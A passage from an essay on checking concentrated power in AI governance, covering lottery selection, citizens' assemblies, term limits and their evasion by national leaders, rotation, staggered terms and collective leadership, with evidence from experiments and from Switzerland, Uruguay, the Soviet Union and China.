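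"Always" is too strong. The model assumes that a draw removes the trigger, but in the experiment underconfident leaders behaved worse after a draw. The formulas for the two methods are also inconsistent. With half the candidates competent and a test that is right 60% of the time, the chances of the different types of leader add up to 50% under competition but to almost 60% under a draw with a very small *r*. Part of the draw's advantage comes from this inconsistency.

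A simpler comparison is that a draw is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of abuse × harm from abuse > loss of competence

In the experiment, drawing from the top three instead of taking the best reduced the number of correct answers on a 30-question quiz by about 3.4. Among overconfident leaders, abuse fell by 27 percentage points, so the draw was worthwhile if one case of abuse did more harm than losing about 13 correct answers. Among all leaders, abuse fell by only 4 points, so one case would have to do as much harm as losing more than 80 correct answers.

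The loss of competence could be much smaller in practice. If the three finalists for a job are almost equally good, whoever is chosen by lot will be almost as good as the best of them. The loss is large when one candidate is far better than the rest, which may be true of some technical jobs at AI companies.

### When a vote works better than a draw

In *The Social Preferences of Democratically Elected Decision Makers*, a 2017 working paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, Gaudeul and Keser found that elected decision makers were more generous than those drawn by lot. Their 258 participants in Göttingen, Germany, formed groups of six. Three members of each group became decision makers, and each made 16 investment decisions that also affected one of the other three members. Some investments raised the pair's total payoff and others lowered it, and the decision maker's share varied.

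The researchers chose deciders in four ways. Deciders kept the following share of the money on average:

| How the group got its deciders | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 63.4% |
| Best scores in a mathematics test | 63.7% |
| Vote, with test results hidden | 61.1% |
| Vote, with test results shown | 59.6% |

The difference between elected and unelected deciders is small but probably not due to chance. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, deciders drawn by lot were no more modest than those who had earned the role in the test.

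Voters didn't pick kinder people. They knew only a few adjectives that each candidate had chosen to describe themselves, and they preferred candidates who called themselves thorough or relaxed. Only "trustful" was associated with giving more, and it didn't win votes. So the vote itself seems to have changed how the elected deciders behaved, perhaps because they felt responsible to those who had trusted them. Of the elected deciders, 64% approved of how they had got the role, compared with 41% of those drawn by lot.

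These candidates couldn't campaign or make promises, and they had no record they could make look better. In the Copenhagen election experiment described earlier, candidates could pretend to be generous, and the winners were no better than leaders picked at random. Being trusted may therefore improve people's behaviour, even though competing for trust rewards those who pretend to deserve it. A procedure like Basel's could keep some of the benefit of being trusted, because finalists have their colleagues' votes but can't be sure of winning by courting them.

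### The Swiss vote on judges

Switzerland recently considered choosing judges for its highest court partly by lottery. Parliament elects federal judges for six-year terms and divides the seats among the parties, so a candidate normally needs a party's backing. Judges also pay part of their salary to their party. Critics say this makes them dependent on politicians who can refuse to re-elect them.

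A Swiss popular initiative proposed choosing judges by lot from candidates whom an independent commission of experts had selected as qualified. Judges would have stayed in office until five years after the normal retirement age, unless they seriously neglected their duties or became unable to work. The government objected that a draw rewards luck rather than merit and would weaken the judges' democratic legitimacy. In November 2021, about 68% of voters and every canton rejected the proposal.

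The vote shows that it can be hard to win support for a lottery, even among people who are used to voting on constitutional changes. That matters because an office-holder whose selection the public thinks absurd will have trouble standing up to a powerful company or minister. But many people may have disliked the near-permanent terms more than the draw, and the vote doesn't show whether the method would have worked.

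### How citizens' assemblies choose their members

The most common political use of sortition today is the citizens' assembly, a group drawn by lottery to resemble the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members chosen this way and a judge as chair. It recommended legalising abortion, and voters then lifted the constitutional ban in a referendum.

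Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of randomly chosen households, and most people ignore the invitation. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 letters in 2019, and about 1,700 people volunteered for 110 places. Organisers then hold a second, stratified draw among the volunteers, using quotas to match the population in age, gender, education, region and sometimes opinion.

Quotas conflict with giving everyone the same chance. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and an assembly of ten needs five graduates and five non-graduates. Each graduate has a 6% chance of a place, while each non-graduate has a 25% chance. When there are many quotas, volunteers with some combinations of characteristics can have almost no chance. Older software often made this worse by filling the seats one at a time, starting with the quota that was hardest to fill.

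*Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that draws a whole assembly at once. It finds assemblies that meet every quota and gives each a probability, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a place has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. A single draw picks one assembly. There are far too many possible assemblies to list, so the algorithm generates only those that would improve the result. On data from ten real assemblies, it made volunteers' chances much more equal than the older software did, and organisers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies.

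### The volunteers' bias

A selection algorithm can choose only from people who volunteered. Suppose half the population trusts the government, and 8% of those people accept an invitation but only 2% of everyone else does. Then 80% of the volunteers trust the government. Quotas for age and gender won't correct this if trust is equally common across ages and genders. A quota for trust would correct it, but only if organisers thought to ask about trust and people answered honestly.

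Nobody can measure dangerous traits well enough to set a quota for them. If 25% of volunteers are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a lottery for a single position has a 25% chance of picking a dangerous person.

A large body is much safer. If 100 people came from the same pool, about 25 would be dangerous, but the chance of a dangerous majority would be less than one in a million. Lotteries therefore suit assemblies better than chief executives, unless a few dangerous members can dominate the rest. Organisers can also reduce self-selection by paying members, providing childcare and visiting people who didn't reply. Compulsory service, as on juries, would reduce it further, though it would force some people with no interest in the work to take part.

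### Who steers the members, and who can remove them

The organisers of an assembly choose the question, the experts and often the options members consider. A company that ran an assembly on its own products could therefore get a convenient answer without rigging the draw. The usual safeguards are an oversight group that includes the sponsor's critics, published evidence, and a right for members to call their own witnesses. They help only if the sponsor can't override them.

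Members also know less than specialists. Supporters of assemblies reply that elected politicians do too, and that members have time to question experts. This reply is convincing for choices about values, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, but less so where experts disagree about facts, because members may believe whichever expert explains things best.

The hardest objection to answer is that voters can't hold someone accountable who never stands for re-election. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected politicians with people chosen by lot, argues that elections don't provide real accountability either. He thinks voters know too little about complex policies to judge their representatives, so powerful interests decide which candidates are viable (according to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero*, 2014). He may be right about ordinary legislation, but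 voters sometimes remove leaders after an obvious disaster. Office-holders chosen by lot need some other check, such as the Athenian audit. They can also take bribes once their names are known, which Athens dealt with by assigning jurors to courts on the morning of the trial.

Giving an assembly no power avoids much of this, but the political theorist Buchstein observed that members lose motivation when their work has little connection to the final decision. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others, and many members felt betrayed.

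### Proposals for AI

The easiest proposal to carry out is to draw the members of an AI company's ethics board by lot. Zeitoun, Osterloh and Frey suggested in 2014 that companies choose stakeholder representatives this way, and the idea carries over to the people an AI system affects. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one of its members. With a draw, Google would not have had to defend its choices, though employees might still have disliked some of the members. The company would also still decide what the board could see.

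A global assembly is more ambitious. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the campaign group Connected by Data, sets out several designs, from a single independent assembly to a series of linked local discussions. The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change is a precedent. Its organisers chose 100 places by lottery, weighted by population, and local groups near each place then found candidates for a second lottery. This method reaches people who would never answer a mailed invitation, but it gives the local groups a lot of influence over who takes part. No world government exists to carry out a global assembly's decisions, so the assembly would depend on companies and states to act on them.

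Assemblies are well suited to questions of value, such as which uses of AI to forbid and how much risk to accept, but not to urgent or technical questions, such as why a model has started behaving dangerously. Answering those takes specialists and perhaps secret information, and the answer may be needed within hours, while assemblies usually meet over several weekends.

Emergency decisions still involve value judgments, such as whether to shut down a system that hospitals rely on. An assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and another could later review whether they kept within those limits. The second assembly would need access to records and the power to question the people responsible, or it would have to rely on those people's own account. But whoever declares the emergency would still decide when the assembly's ordinary rules stop applying.

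### What AI assemblies and company forums have decided

Public panels have shown that ordinary people can make fairly subtle choices about AI. In 2019, two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total considered whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain its decisions when it can't be both, a question on which machine learning experts have no special authority. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much.

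Other panels have dealt with AI policy as a whole. In 2023, a People's Panel on AI with 11 members drawn by lot followed events around the British government's AI Safety Summit and called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens involved. Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents during its presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, which, like the People's Panel, could only advise.

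Companies have mostly asked about how their products behave. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. After hearing arguments and questioning experts, most participants accepted that chatbots could act like humans and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Meta had chosen the subject, and the conclusions suited it well enough. That doesn't make them wrong, but a forum on whether Meta should publish its models' weights would have better tested its willingness to listen.

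Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants were a survey sample who used an online voting tool and did not meet to deliberate. The resulting set of rules, or constitution, shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's constitution and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to the constitution of its product.

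In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It compared their judgements with its model specification and changed some passages where the two disagreed, but it decided for itself which changes to make.

Members of the public have already influenced what companies tell their models to do, but in each case the company chose the question and could ignore the answer. A company could give up some of that freedom without handing over control by letting an outside body set the questions and promising in advance to either adopt the answers or publish its reasons for refusing. Choosing participants by lottery would then matter more, because people with a stake in the result would have a reason to try to join.

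## Term limits and rotation

Even a perfect test or a fair lottery would not stop power from changing people once they have it. In the Swiss leadership game, more power made honest students more selfish too. A term limit removes every leader after a set time, including the good ones, so nobody has to prove that a leader has changed for the worse. That helps because the people best placed to notice a change often owe their jobs to the leader.

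A term limit also caps the damage a bad leader can do when that damage builds up over time. It lets people choose the next leader without competition from an incumbent who controls staff, money and publicity. An office that nobody can keep for long is also less attractive to people who want power for its own sake.

*Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, by Smart and Sturm, suggests that term limits can also make politicians less likely to hide unpopular aims. A politician who can win only one more term has less to gain from hiding such aims than one who hopes to stay for decades, and is more likely to act on them early, while voters can still deny the politician another term. In the paper's model, a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off than no limit. If the model is right, limits would expose some of the pretenders who did so well in the Copenhagen election experiment.

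### Hamilton's case against limits

The proposed American constitution let presidents run again as often as they liked, and Hamilton defended this in *The Federalist Papers No. 72* (1788). He thought most people do their duty less well when good conduct can't keep them in office longer. Under a term limit, even a president who loved fame would hesitate to begin a great project that a hostile or less able successor would finish. A greedy president would take what he could before leaving, but he might stay honest if he hoped to keep the job, so that "his avarice might be a guard upon his avarice". An ambitious president who couldn't run again would be tempted to hold on to power illegally.

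Hamilton also objected to losing leaders just when they had learned the job, or in the middle of a war. He thought frequent changes would make policy unstable, because new leaders like to prove themselves by undoing their predecessors' work. He also doubted that having half a dozen former presidents wandering about "like discontented ghosts" would make the country calmer.

His main argument works only if the leader might lose. A president who is certain to win again has no more reason to please voters than one in a final term. The same is true of a founder who controls most of a company's votes. In such cases, a term limit would remove little accountability, because there was little to begin with.

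### What people do in their last term

*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared American governors who could run again with governors who couldn't, using data from 1950 to 1986. When Democratic governors were in their final term, taxes and spending were higher and state income was lower. But when Besley and Case added data up to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect on taxes and spending had gradually faded.

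Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). Many of the earlier governors could serve only one term, while most later ones could serve two. A governor in a second and final term cannot run for re-election, but has already won once as the incumbent and has had years to learn the job.

A simplified version of their model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose half of all candidates are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they try hard and succeed 60% of the time if they don't, while incompetent ones always fail. Governors try hard only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who succeed. The chances of success are then:

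| | Cannot run again | Can run again |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 30% | 50% |
| Second term | 60% | 100% |

A single term is the worst arrangement here because governors have no reason to try and voters have had no chance to vote out incompetent ones.

Alt and his colleagues tested this on 14 states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit. They compared governors in the same state under the two rules, allowing for national trends, the state's own trend, its income and population, and which party was in power. The table compares two kinds of governor with those who could serve only one term:

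| | First term, can run again | Second term, cannot run again |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
| Cost of borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (could be chance) |

The first column measures accountability and the second measures competence. The two effects are about the same size, which would explain why the effect Besley and Case found faded. As two-term limits spread, governors in their final term made less effort but were better at the job.

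Low taxes and spending are a debatable measure of good government, and someone who wanted better schools might draw the opposite conclusion from the table. Alt and colleagues also can't tell whether second-term governors do better because voters have removed the bad ones or because those who remain have gained experience.

Brazil provides direct evidence on abuse. In 2003 the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each, who spent about a week checking how the town had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2010), Ferraz and Finan used the reports on 476 towns to estimate how much had been lost to rigged contracts, inflated bills and theft. In one town, the officials buying school lunches advertised each contract an hour before the deadline, and only a company owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

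Brazilian mayors can serve two terms in a row. The share of money stolen was 27% lower under first-term mayors, who could run again, than under second-term mayors. For an average town, the difference was about $55,000.

Ferraz and Finan also checked whether second-term mayors stole more because they had more practice. They found much the same gap when they compared mayors with equal political experience, and when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who later won re-election. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, they found little difference between first-term and second-term mayors. Practice should make stealing easier everywhere, so this suggests that mayors were responding to the chance of getting caught and losing office. Ferraz and Finan couldn't rule out learning entirely, and towns with a newspaper or radio station may differ from others in many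 ways. Still, the results suggest that outside scrutiny can replace much of the restraint that comes from seeking re-election, and so make a term limit less harmful.

*How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) compared about 6,000 American state legislators with themselves at different times, which avoids having to assume that different politicians are alike. In their last permitted term, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less in committees and missed more votes. The change was largest among those who never sought office again, so the hope of winning another office seems to keep some legislators working when they can't run again for their current one.

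Pleasing voters isn't always good, either. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives*, a study of seven states, found that legislators brought less state money to their own districts when they couldn't run again. Such spending often benefits one district at everyone else's expense, so less of it may be better for the state.

### Who gains when office-holders leave

American states have also tested whether term limits attract a different kind of politician. Voters and legislatures in 21 states adopted limits on state legislators in the early 1990s, and 15 still had them in 2011. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews the results. Turnover rose sharply in some states, and in 1998 newcomers took 60% of the seats in Michigan's lower house.

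But the newcomers were no less interested in long political careers than the people they replaced, and they were at least as likely to have held elected office before as their counterparts in states without limits. When they reached their limit, they looked for another office. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. Term limits didn't deter ambitious people, perhaps because the job could still lead to another. Basel's lottery, which could end a career at any stage, seems to have deterred more of them.

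Limits also moved power to people they didn't cover. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. The survey found that where limits applied, governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence over laws, while committee chairs and majority-party leaders had lost it. An earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell suggested that legislative staff might have gained influence too.

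Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) describes a study that also found that lobbyists gained influence. In the study's four detailed case studies, legislators made far fewer changes to the governor's budget after limits took effect. The budgets are the most convincing evidence because they record what legislators did. Much of the rest is the opinion of people who worked in the legislatures, some of whom had just lost power or were about to lose it.

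### How leaders escape their limits

A term limit doesn't constrain a leader who can remove it. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied presidents in 106 countries whose permitted time in office was due to end between 2000 and 2018. About a third of those who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

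None of them simply ignored the constitution. The table gives the main route in each attempt, though some presidents tried more than one:

| Route | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and rule through them | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
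| Total | 60 | 40 |

Leaders who want to outstay a term limit probably favour amending it because that makes staying in office legal. But amendment is also the most public route, which gives opponents time to organise. Ruling through a successor usually fails because a successor with real powers may start to use them.

In March 2018, China's National People's Congress removed the two-term limit on the presidency, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour. China is not among the 60 attempts because Xi Jinping's second term as president still had five years to run. Versteeg and colleagues note that the Chinese government regularly violates the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it. A term limit is harder to ignore because anyone can tell when a president has exceeded it. But the limit had never applied to Xi's more powerful position as head of the Communist Party, so he could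 have stepped down as president and remained in charge.

Leaders have continued to evade term limits. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026) counts at least 36 countries whose current leaders have changed the rules or benefited from a change. One of these leaders is Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who said on taking power in 1986 that Africa's problem was leaders who overstay, and who was still president 40 years later. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008 when he reached the Russian limit of two consecutive terms, returned as president in 2012, and later got his term count reset. In 2024 Togo's legislature created a powerful new post with no term limit, which the president then took.

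Courts have rarely stopped leaders from evading term limits. Versteeg and colleagues found that only one national court, Colombia's, had halted an attempt, while courts had helped in 30% of the successful attempts. A more recent tactic is to argue in court that a term limit violates the leader's human rights. *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits* (2025) describes the use of this argument in Bolivia, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua.

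Widespread public resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. It worked best when it united groups with little else in common, such as students, unions, businesses and clergy. In 2014 a broad coalition in Burkina Faso stopped a vote that would have let President Compaoré stay in office, according to NDI's *Holding the Line*. In Senegal, the constitutional court blocked President Sall's attempt to delay the 2024 election, and NDI thinks mass opposition made the judges bolder.

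Other politicians can be just as important. Nigeria's President Obasanjo failed to get a third term in 2006 partly because senators from his own party voted against it, and Grothe and Vaughan report that powerful figures in Indonesia's ruling coalition stopped President Widodo from running again. Such people may act on principle, but they may also want the office themselves. In that case one person's ambition blocks another's, as Madison planned, but this requires allies who have their own power base.

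Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, found that leaders in established democracies almost always respect their term limits. These countries also have free newspapers, rival parties and armies that stay out of politics, all of which help enforce the limits. Countries without these institutions have the greatest need for term limits, but the limits are also most likely to fail there.

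A company's term limit should cover every position from which the same person could rule, and the chief executive and their allies should not be able to change it. A founder who resigns as chief executive but keeps most of the votes can still control the company, much as Putin kept power when he moved from president to prime minister in 2008. For states, the main worry is that public resistance would protect term limits much less if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse to suppress protesters.

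### Taking turns

Rotation differs from a term limit because everyone knows in advance that the position will pass to someone else, and often who that will be. The Swiss presidency is the usual example. Each year parliament elects one of the seven members of the Federal Council, the country's joint executive, as president. Nobody can serve two years in a row, and by custom the members take turns in order of seniority.

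The Swiss system shows that a government can change its president every year and remain stable, but it is weak evidence that rotating real control would work. The president chairs meetings of the seven-member Federal Council and represents the country, but can't give orders to the other six members. Each member also runs a ministry, often for many years, so little expertise is lost in the yearly change. A year in sole charge of a frontier AI company would be far more attractive to someone who wants power than a year as Swiss president.

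For years, the Chinese technology company Huawei has rotated one of its top positions among a few senior executives every six months. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, kept a veto over major decisions throughout. That probably made the changes less disruptive, but it also meant the most powerful person never rotated.

Term limits on individuals don't stop a group from keeping power. Mexican presidents could serve only one six-year term, yet a single party supplied every president for more than 70 years. Five friends who took turns controlling an AI could keep power within their group in the same way. To prevent this, somebody outside the group has to choose at least some of the people who take turns.

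### Staggered and single terms

Staggered terms end at different times, so no single election or appointment replaces a whole board. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has seven governors with 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would appoint two in each four-year term and would reach a majority of four only towards the end of a second term. Many governors leave early, which gives presidents more appointments than the staggered schedule alone would.

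Staggering board members' terms keeps experienced people on the board and gives others time to notice an attempt to take it over. It also protects a bad majority, since voters or shareholders need several elections to remove it. Some companies, including Anthropic, have staggered boards, and investors often complain that these boards protect managers who should be replaced.

Officials limited to a single term are never held accountable by the need to win reappointment, and sometimes the limit is meant to free them from that pressure. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so they can't win another term by pleasing the governments that chose them. The chair of the Federal Reserve serves a renewable four-year term and needs the president's support to get another. The Swiss judges who must ask parliament for re-election are similarly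 dependent.

The value of barring officials from another term depends on whom they would otherwise have to please to keep the job. Mayors have to please the public, and the Brazilian evidence suggests that the public loses money when mayors cannot run again. A regulator, however, may have to please the minister or company they are supposed to resist. A single long term suits that kind of job, provided someone else can audit the regulator and dismiss them for misconduct.

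### How long chief executives stay useful

Few companies have formal term limits for chief executives, so the evidence comes from comparing those who stayed for different lengths of time. In a 2006 paper, Henderson, Miller and Hambrick studied 98 chief executives in the American food industry and 228 in the computer industry. The food companies did steadily better the longer their chief executive stayed, until performance fell under the few who served more than 10 to 15 years. Performance at the computer companies was highest when the chief executive started and declined from then on. The researchers suspected that the computer executives' ideas went out of date faster than they could learn new ones.

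In a study of 356 American companies, Luo, Kanuri and Andrews put the best tenure for a leader at about 4.8 years. Relations with employees kept improving after that, but relations with customers got worse, perhaps because long-serving leaders relied more on their own staff for information.

AI changes faster than computing did, so these results give some reason to expect its leaders to become less effective quickly. But boards tend to dismiss chief executives who do badly, so the long-serving ones are a select group, and an unusually good founder might stay effective for longer. The studies also measured company performance, which is weak evidence of whether leaders were becoming more dangerous.

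### When one term covers everything that matters

Term limits assume that harm builds up slowly enough for the next leader to repair it. AI may break that assumption. Suppose that the most important decisions about advanced AI all fall within a single year, and that nobody knows in advance which year it will be. If leaders serve fixed terms of *T* years and the decisive period lasts *D* years, the chance that one person is in charge for all of it is

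1 − *D*/*T*

as long as *D* is no longer than *T*. The average number of handovers during the period is *D*/*T*. For a decisive period of one year:

| Length of term | Chance that one person is in charge throughout | Average number of handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 years | 75% | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1 year | 0% | 1 |
| 6 months | 0% | 2 |

With a four-year term, a dangerous leader who holds office when the period begins will probably still hold it when the period ends. Even a handover halfway through may come too late, because the leader may already have decided whom the AI obeys, and that decision could bind every successor.

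Shorter terms would help with this but would also weaken the leader. If it takes six months to learn enough to question the technical staff, a leader with a one-year term depends on them for half of it, and one with a six-month term depends on them throughout. Even limits of six to twelve years shifted power away from American state legislators. In an AI company, power would probably shift to the engineers and managers who stay, whom nobody elected or screened for the top job. If AI systems did much of the staff's work, power could shift to whoever instructs those systems.

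A fixed end to a leader's term also creates a danger. Suppose a chief executive must leave in six months and expects a decisive AI system to be ready in eight. An executive like the ambitious man Hamilton described would have a strong reason to rush the work, skip safety tests or look for a way to stay.

One alternative is to tie the review to events. A leader's authority could lapse before each major training run, or whenever a model passes an agreed level of ability, unless an independent body renews it. The body would then review the leader's position when the stakes rose, even if the last review was recent. A competent leader could stay, so much less experience would be lost.

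The weak point is who decides whether the event has happened. A leader who controlled the tests could report that the model was just below the threshold, or split a large training run into smaller ones. The reviewers would need their own access to the models and enough expertise to use it. The leader's authority would also need to end by default if the review didn't take place. Otherwise a leader could keep power by delaying the review, as some presidents have done by delaying elections.

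## Collective leadership

A term limit does nothing about a dangerous leader until the term ends. Collective leadership can restrain one from the first day, if enough of the other leaders are fit for the job and willing to object. It takes several forms:

- Majority rule: more than half the members must agree before the group acts.
- Mutual veto: everyone must agree, so any member can stop a decision.
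- Divided powers: different people hold different keys. At an AI company, one person might control the computing power, another the model's weights and another the model specification.

### How many people must agree

Suppose five people lead an organisation, each has a 20% chance of being unfit, and these chances are independent. Assume also that unfit members work together and fit ones resist them. The chance that at least three of the five are unfit is

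10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. The same method gives the chances for other voting rules:

| Members who must agree to act | Chance that unfit members can act on their own | Chance that unfit members can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 (mutual veto) | 0.03% | 67% |

With a single leader, there is a 20% chance of abuse and a 20% chance that somebody unfit can obstruct everything. Majority rule reduces both chances, but letting any member of a group act alone makes abuse more than three times as likely as with a single leader. Giving every member a veto almost rules out abuse, but raises the chance that somebody unfit can obstruct everything to 67%.

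The best voting rule therefore depends on how easily the decision can be undone. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to require four or five votes. Pausing a model is usually easy to undo, so one or two votes might be enough.

Dividing powers works like a mutual veto if every action needs the agreement of everyone who holds a share of power. If each person runs one area alone, there is a 67% chance that somebody unfit runs at least one of them. On average, unfit people still hold 20% of the power, as they would with single leaders, but they rarely hold all of it. This is an improvement only if nobody can do great harm by controlling a single area.

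### When one person picks the members

The gain disappears if one person picks all five members. That person has a 20% chance of being unfit, and an unfit person will presumably pick a compliant majority. So even if a fit person always chose well, the chance of an unfit majority would be 20%, the same as the risk with a single leader. If a fit person chose no better than chance, the risk would rise to about 25%.

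Members can also resemble each other because they come from the same company or circle of friends. If there is a chance *c* that all five are alike, either all fit or all unfit, the chance of an unfit majority is

0.2*c* + 0.058(1 − *c*)

With *c* at one half, this is 13%, and half the benefit of having a group has gone.

### Switzerland's seven ministers

Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council, with its rotating presidency, has governed since 1848. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Composition of the Swiss government*, the members decide among themselves who runs which ministry. Parliament elects or re-elects them every four years, as About Switzerland's *The Federal Council* (2021) explains. Neither parliament nor the president can dismiss them between elections, so a member can oppose a colleague without risking immediate dismissal.

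The members also come from rival parties. From 1959 to 2003, the four largest parties shared the seats by a "magic formula" of two, two, two and one. Mazzoleni and Rayner note that this doesn't fit coalition theories, which usually predict that parties will take in no more partners than they need. Swissinfo attributes this power-sharing to strategy rather than a love of compromise. One likely reason is that a large party left out of government could collect signatures against one law after another and force referendums on them.

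Kaspar Villiger, a Swiss minister from 1989 to 2003, thinks uncontrolled executive power makes serious political and economic crashes more likely. He also thinks Swiss ministers can risk being unpopular when the national interest requires it, Swissinfo reports. He is describing a government he belonged to, but its long survival is some evidence for his view.

The Federal Council also has limited power. In Swissinfo's *The strengths of a 'weak' Swiss government*, Adrian Vatter, a political scientist in Bern, calls it legally one of the weakest governments in Europe. Voters can overturn laws, and the cantons keep many powers. Such limits protect the country from its ministers, much as similar limits protected Venice from its Doge. A council that controlled the world's most capable AI would tempt its members much more than the Federal Council does.

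### Uruguay's two attempts

Uruguay has twice adopted and then abolished a version of the Swiss system. President José Batlle y Ordóñez, who had lived in Switzerland between his two terms, proposed a council in 1913 because he thought Uruguayan presidents tended to become dictators. His opponents forced a compromise. From 1919, a president ran foreign affairs, the armed forces and the interior ministry, while a council of nine ran most other ministries, including finance and education.

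This worked while the economy was growing. During the depression of the 1930s, the president and the council quarrelled over what to do, according to Country Studies' *The Constitution*. In 1933 President Gabriel Terra carried out a coup, and a new constitution abolished the council the following year. The compromise had divided the government's powers but left the president with the ones most useful in a coup.

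In 1952 Uruguay replaced the president with a council of nine, six from the largest party and three from the runner-up. The six took turns as chair, a year at a time. According to Alisky's *El rechazo del sistema de presidencia pluralista por los partidos políticos uruguayos*, the council acted quickly when it faced open disorder, such as violent strikes in 1952 and student riots in 1958. It had more difficulty with the economy, because its members disagreed about the remedy. In 1959 they studied advice from the International Monetary Fund for several weeks and then proposed very mild budget cuts. When a single president received similar advice in 1967, he had his cabinet draw up a detailed austerity programme within two weeks.

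By then, nearly 59% of voters had chosen to bring back the presidency. The new president could act faster, but the cost of living still rose by 136% in 1967, more than in any year under the council. Both councils fell during economic crises that had much to do with world markets, and such crises bring down single leaders too. Uruguay is therefore weaker evidence against collective leadership than it first appears.

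The second council had its own flaw. Its majority came from one party whose factions were seldom united, and its minority members had little influence. Sacchi, in *Partidos, fracciones y gobierno en el segundo colegiado*, found that these governments relied on factions of the ruling party and never on a deal between factions of different parties. The parties did cooperate over jobs, splitting the top posts in state enterprises by a fixed ratio. This kept the peace but made some enterprises inefficient. It also meant that the parties shared the gains instead of checking each other as Madison's plan requires.

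In June 1973, six years after Uruguay went back to a single president, President Juan María Bordaberry and the army dissolved parliament, and civilian rule did not return until 1985. A council might not have stopped the army, but Batlle's fear of what a single president could do was reasonable.

### The Soviet Union and China

After Lenin died in 1924, the Politburo, the Communist Party's small top committee, was supposed to lead the Soviet Union jointly. Stalin had been the party's general secretary since 1922, a job that seemed dull but let him place officials throughout the party. Those officials influenced who attended the congresses that chose the leadership. Stalin allied with one group of colleagues after another against the rest, and by the end of 1929 he had no serious rival left in the Politburo.

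Stalin's successors tried collective leadership again in 1953. Four years later, most of the top committee voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader. He appealed to the much larger Central Committee, where many members owed him their careers, and it expelled his main opponents instead. His colleagues removed him in 1964, after he had alienated many of those supporters. They agreed that nobody should again be both party leader and prime minister, but Leonid Brezhnev gradually became dominant as party leader alone.

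Even this weak form of collective leadership was much better than Stalin's rule. Leaders who lost these struggles generally survived, apart from Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, whom the others had executed in 1953.

China's leaders drew a similar lesson from Mao's rule. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping warned against concentrating too much power in one person, and by the 2000s a nine-member Politburo Standing Committee led the country, with members responsible for different areas. But the rules were never firm, and Deng had settled the biggest disputes of the 1980s without ever being party leader, president or prime minister.

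Xi Jinping took command of the armed forces when he became party leader in 2012, whereas his predecessor had waited about two years. An anti-corruption campaign then removed many senior officials, and Xi chaired new bodies that took over much of the policymaking. By the time China dropped its presidential term limit in 2018, power had already moved from the Politburo Standing Committee to Xi, and in 2022 his allies filled the committee. The party defends this change by arguing that it needs a strong "core" leader to fight corruption and keep factions from blocking reform.

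In both countries, one member gained influence over the careers of the people who were supposed to restrain him. This amounted to one person picking all the members, though it happened gradually. In Switzerland, parliament picks the ministers, and no minister controls parliament.

### Whether groups decide well

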